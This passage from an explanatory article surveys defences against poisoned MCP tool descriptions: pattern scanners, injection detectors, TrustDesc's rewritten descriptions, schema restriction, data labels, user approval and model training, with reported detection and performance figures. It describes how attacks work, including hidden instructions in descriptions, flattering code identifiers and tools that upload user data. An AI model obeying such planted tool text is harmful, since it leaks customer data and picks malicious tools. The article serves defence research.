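Software can search descriptions for signs of an attack before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The attacks it missed either used wording its patterns didn't cover or put the instruction outside the description, for example in a tool's results.

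More elaborate detectors did worse against the texts from ContextLeak. Jia and colleagues tested three general detectors of injected instructions and one built for MCP servers. All four missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. These detectors mainly look for instructions, and the malicious texts contained none that stood out.

### Comparing descriptions with code

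A registry could run a program like Shi and colleagues' before it lists a tool. That would catch the PDF converter that uploads files, even though its description looks harmless. It might miss a poisoned description, because an attacker can describe the tool's own function correctly and add an instruction about another tool.

Ye and colleagues go further and replace the publisher's text. Their system, TrustDesc, extracts the code behind each tool, removes the comments, which could contain instructions, and has a language model write a new description. An agent then tries out the tool, and the system deletes any claim that turns out to be wrong. With Gemini 3 Flash, this costs about 1.3 cents and takes 26 seconds per tool.

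TrustDesc generated new versions of seven published examples of poisoned or exaggerated tool descriptions, and none of the new versions contained the harmful wording. This test compared only the texts, without running an agent on them.

An attacker who expects a system like TrustDesc can put flattering words in the function and variable names it reads. Ye and colleagues tested this by pairing tools with copies whose code differed only in those names. Over 15 rounds of adjustments, agents chose the copy with flattering names between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attack sometimes worked, but it didn't improve steadily over the rounds.

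### Withholding data

The shop's software sits between the model and the address checker, so it can control what the model sends. It could reduce the tool's schema to street, postcode and country, limit the length of each field, and reject any call that contains other fields. The customer's complaint about order 4417 would then never reach the publisher, however persuasive the tool's description.

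This is harder for tools that need free text. An email tool has to accept whole paragraphs, and a translation tool may legitimately need the entire conversation. Jia and colleagues warn that strict filters would break such uses. Restricting access to files doesn't help, because the model itself supplies the data to the tool.

Other systems attach labels to data and tools and let information flow only where the labels allow it. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) stresses that this protection depends on people writing the labels correctly. If the shop labels 200 tools, with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all are right is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. One wrong label may be enough for an attacker, so the shop would do better to start with the few tools that send data outside the company.

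### Asking the user

A client can also ask a person for approval before it runs a call. The client must do the asking itself, because a tool's description may falsely state that the tool will ask, as with the exchange orders.

A typical approval prompt shows the call but not the tool description that led to it. An employee who sees that the agent is asking to check an address has no reason to refuse, unless the prompt also shows the call's full arguments and those arguments contain a page of conversation. In the shop's chat, the prompt would go to a customer, who can't be expected to know which tools the shop trusts.

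Even so, much of the industry relies on this kind of review. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the application should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain said that its library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said that developers should connect only servers they trust, though deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. That position leaves the checking to customers like the shop, though there is a case for it, since a developer who installs any other software has to trust its author too.

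### Detailed descriptions and safe ones

Good descriptions and poisoned ones can look alike. Hasan and colleagues recommend including usage guidelines, which are instructions to the model. The improved description of `adj_create` has an instruction to look up the charges first, using another tool. The description of `refund_duplicate_charge` has an instruction to use `adj_create` for partial refunds, and six of the nine false alarms from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner were descriptions that named a related tool in this way. The improved description of `adj_create` is also about 470 characters long, just under the scanner's limit.

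Cutting descriptions to a few words would leave attackers less room, but legitimate tools would then be as hard to recognise as `adj_create` was at first. As a compromise, the hardened test servers in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) keep rules out of the descriptions and enforce them in code. The shop could similarly keep the payments company's facts about `adj_create` and put the order of the steps in its own instructions. This would remove many openings for poisoning, but it would not stop false claims or texts like those from ContextLeak, which look like facts.

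Some defences train the model itself to ignore instructions in tool descriptions, and Jia and colleagues tested how this affects its performance. With Llama 3 8B, two such methods reduced how often agents chose a tool designed to capture the user's request from 43% to 8% and 10%. But in tests without an attack, the quality of the model's arguments fell from 3.6 out of 10 to 2.8 and 2.6, and it chose the right tool slightly less often. A third method harmed performance less but hardly reduced the attacks' success. Even without this training, the model chose the right tool only 18% of the time, so stronger models might lose less.

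Ye and colleagues found no such loss when they replaced the descriptions instead. They gave an agent 208 tasks for 52 real tools. It completed 84.1% with the publishers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with TrustDesc's, across the four models that wrote the replacements. Half the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have favoured them slightly. With a shorter version of the new text that left out the list of functions, the agent completed 86.3%. Descriptions could therefore lose the suspicious wording and keep their detail, as long as the publisher no longer wrote them.

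The new descriptions also helped agents avoid worse tools. Ye and colleagues paired tools with copies that had two features disabled, and agents chose the copies only 14.5% of the time. Agents were worse at noticing missing security checks, and chose copies without them 41.6% of the time.

The shop can't use TrustDesc for `adj_create`, however, because TrustDesc needs a tool's source code, and the payments company runs its code on its own servers. The shop can test the tool and write its own description, or it can trust the company's.
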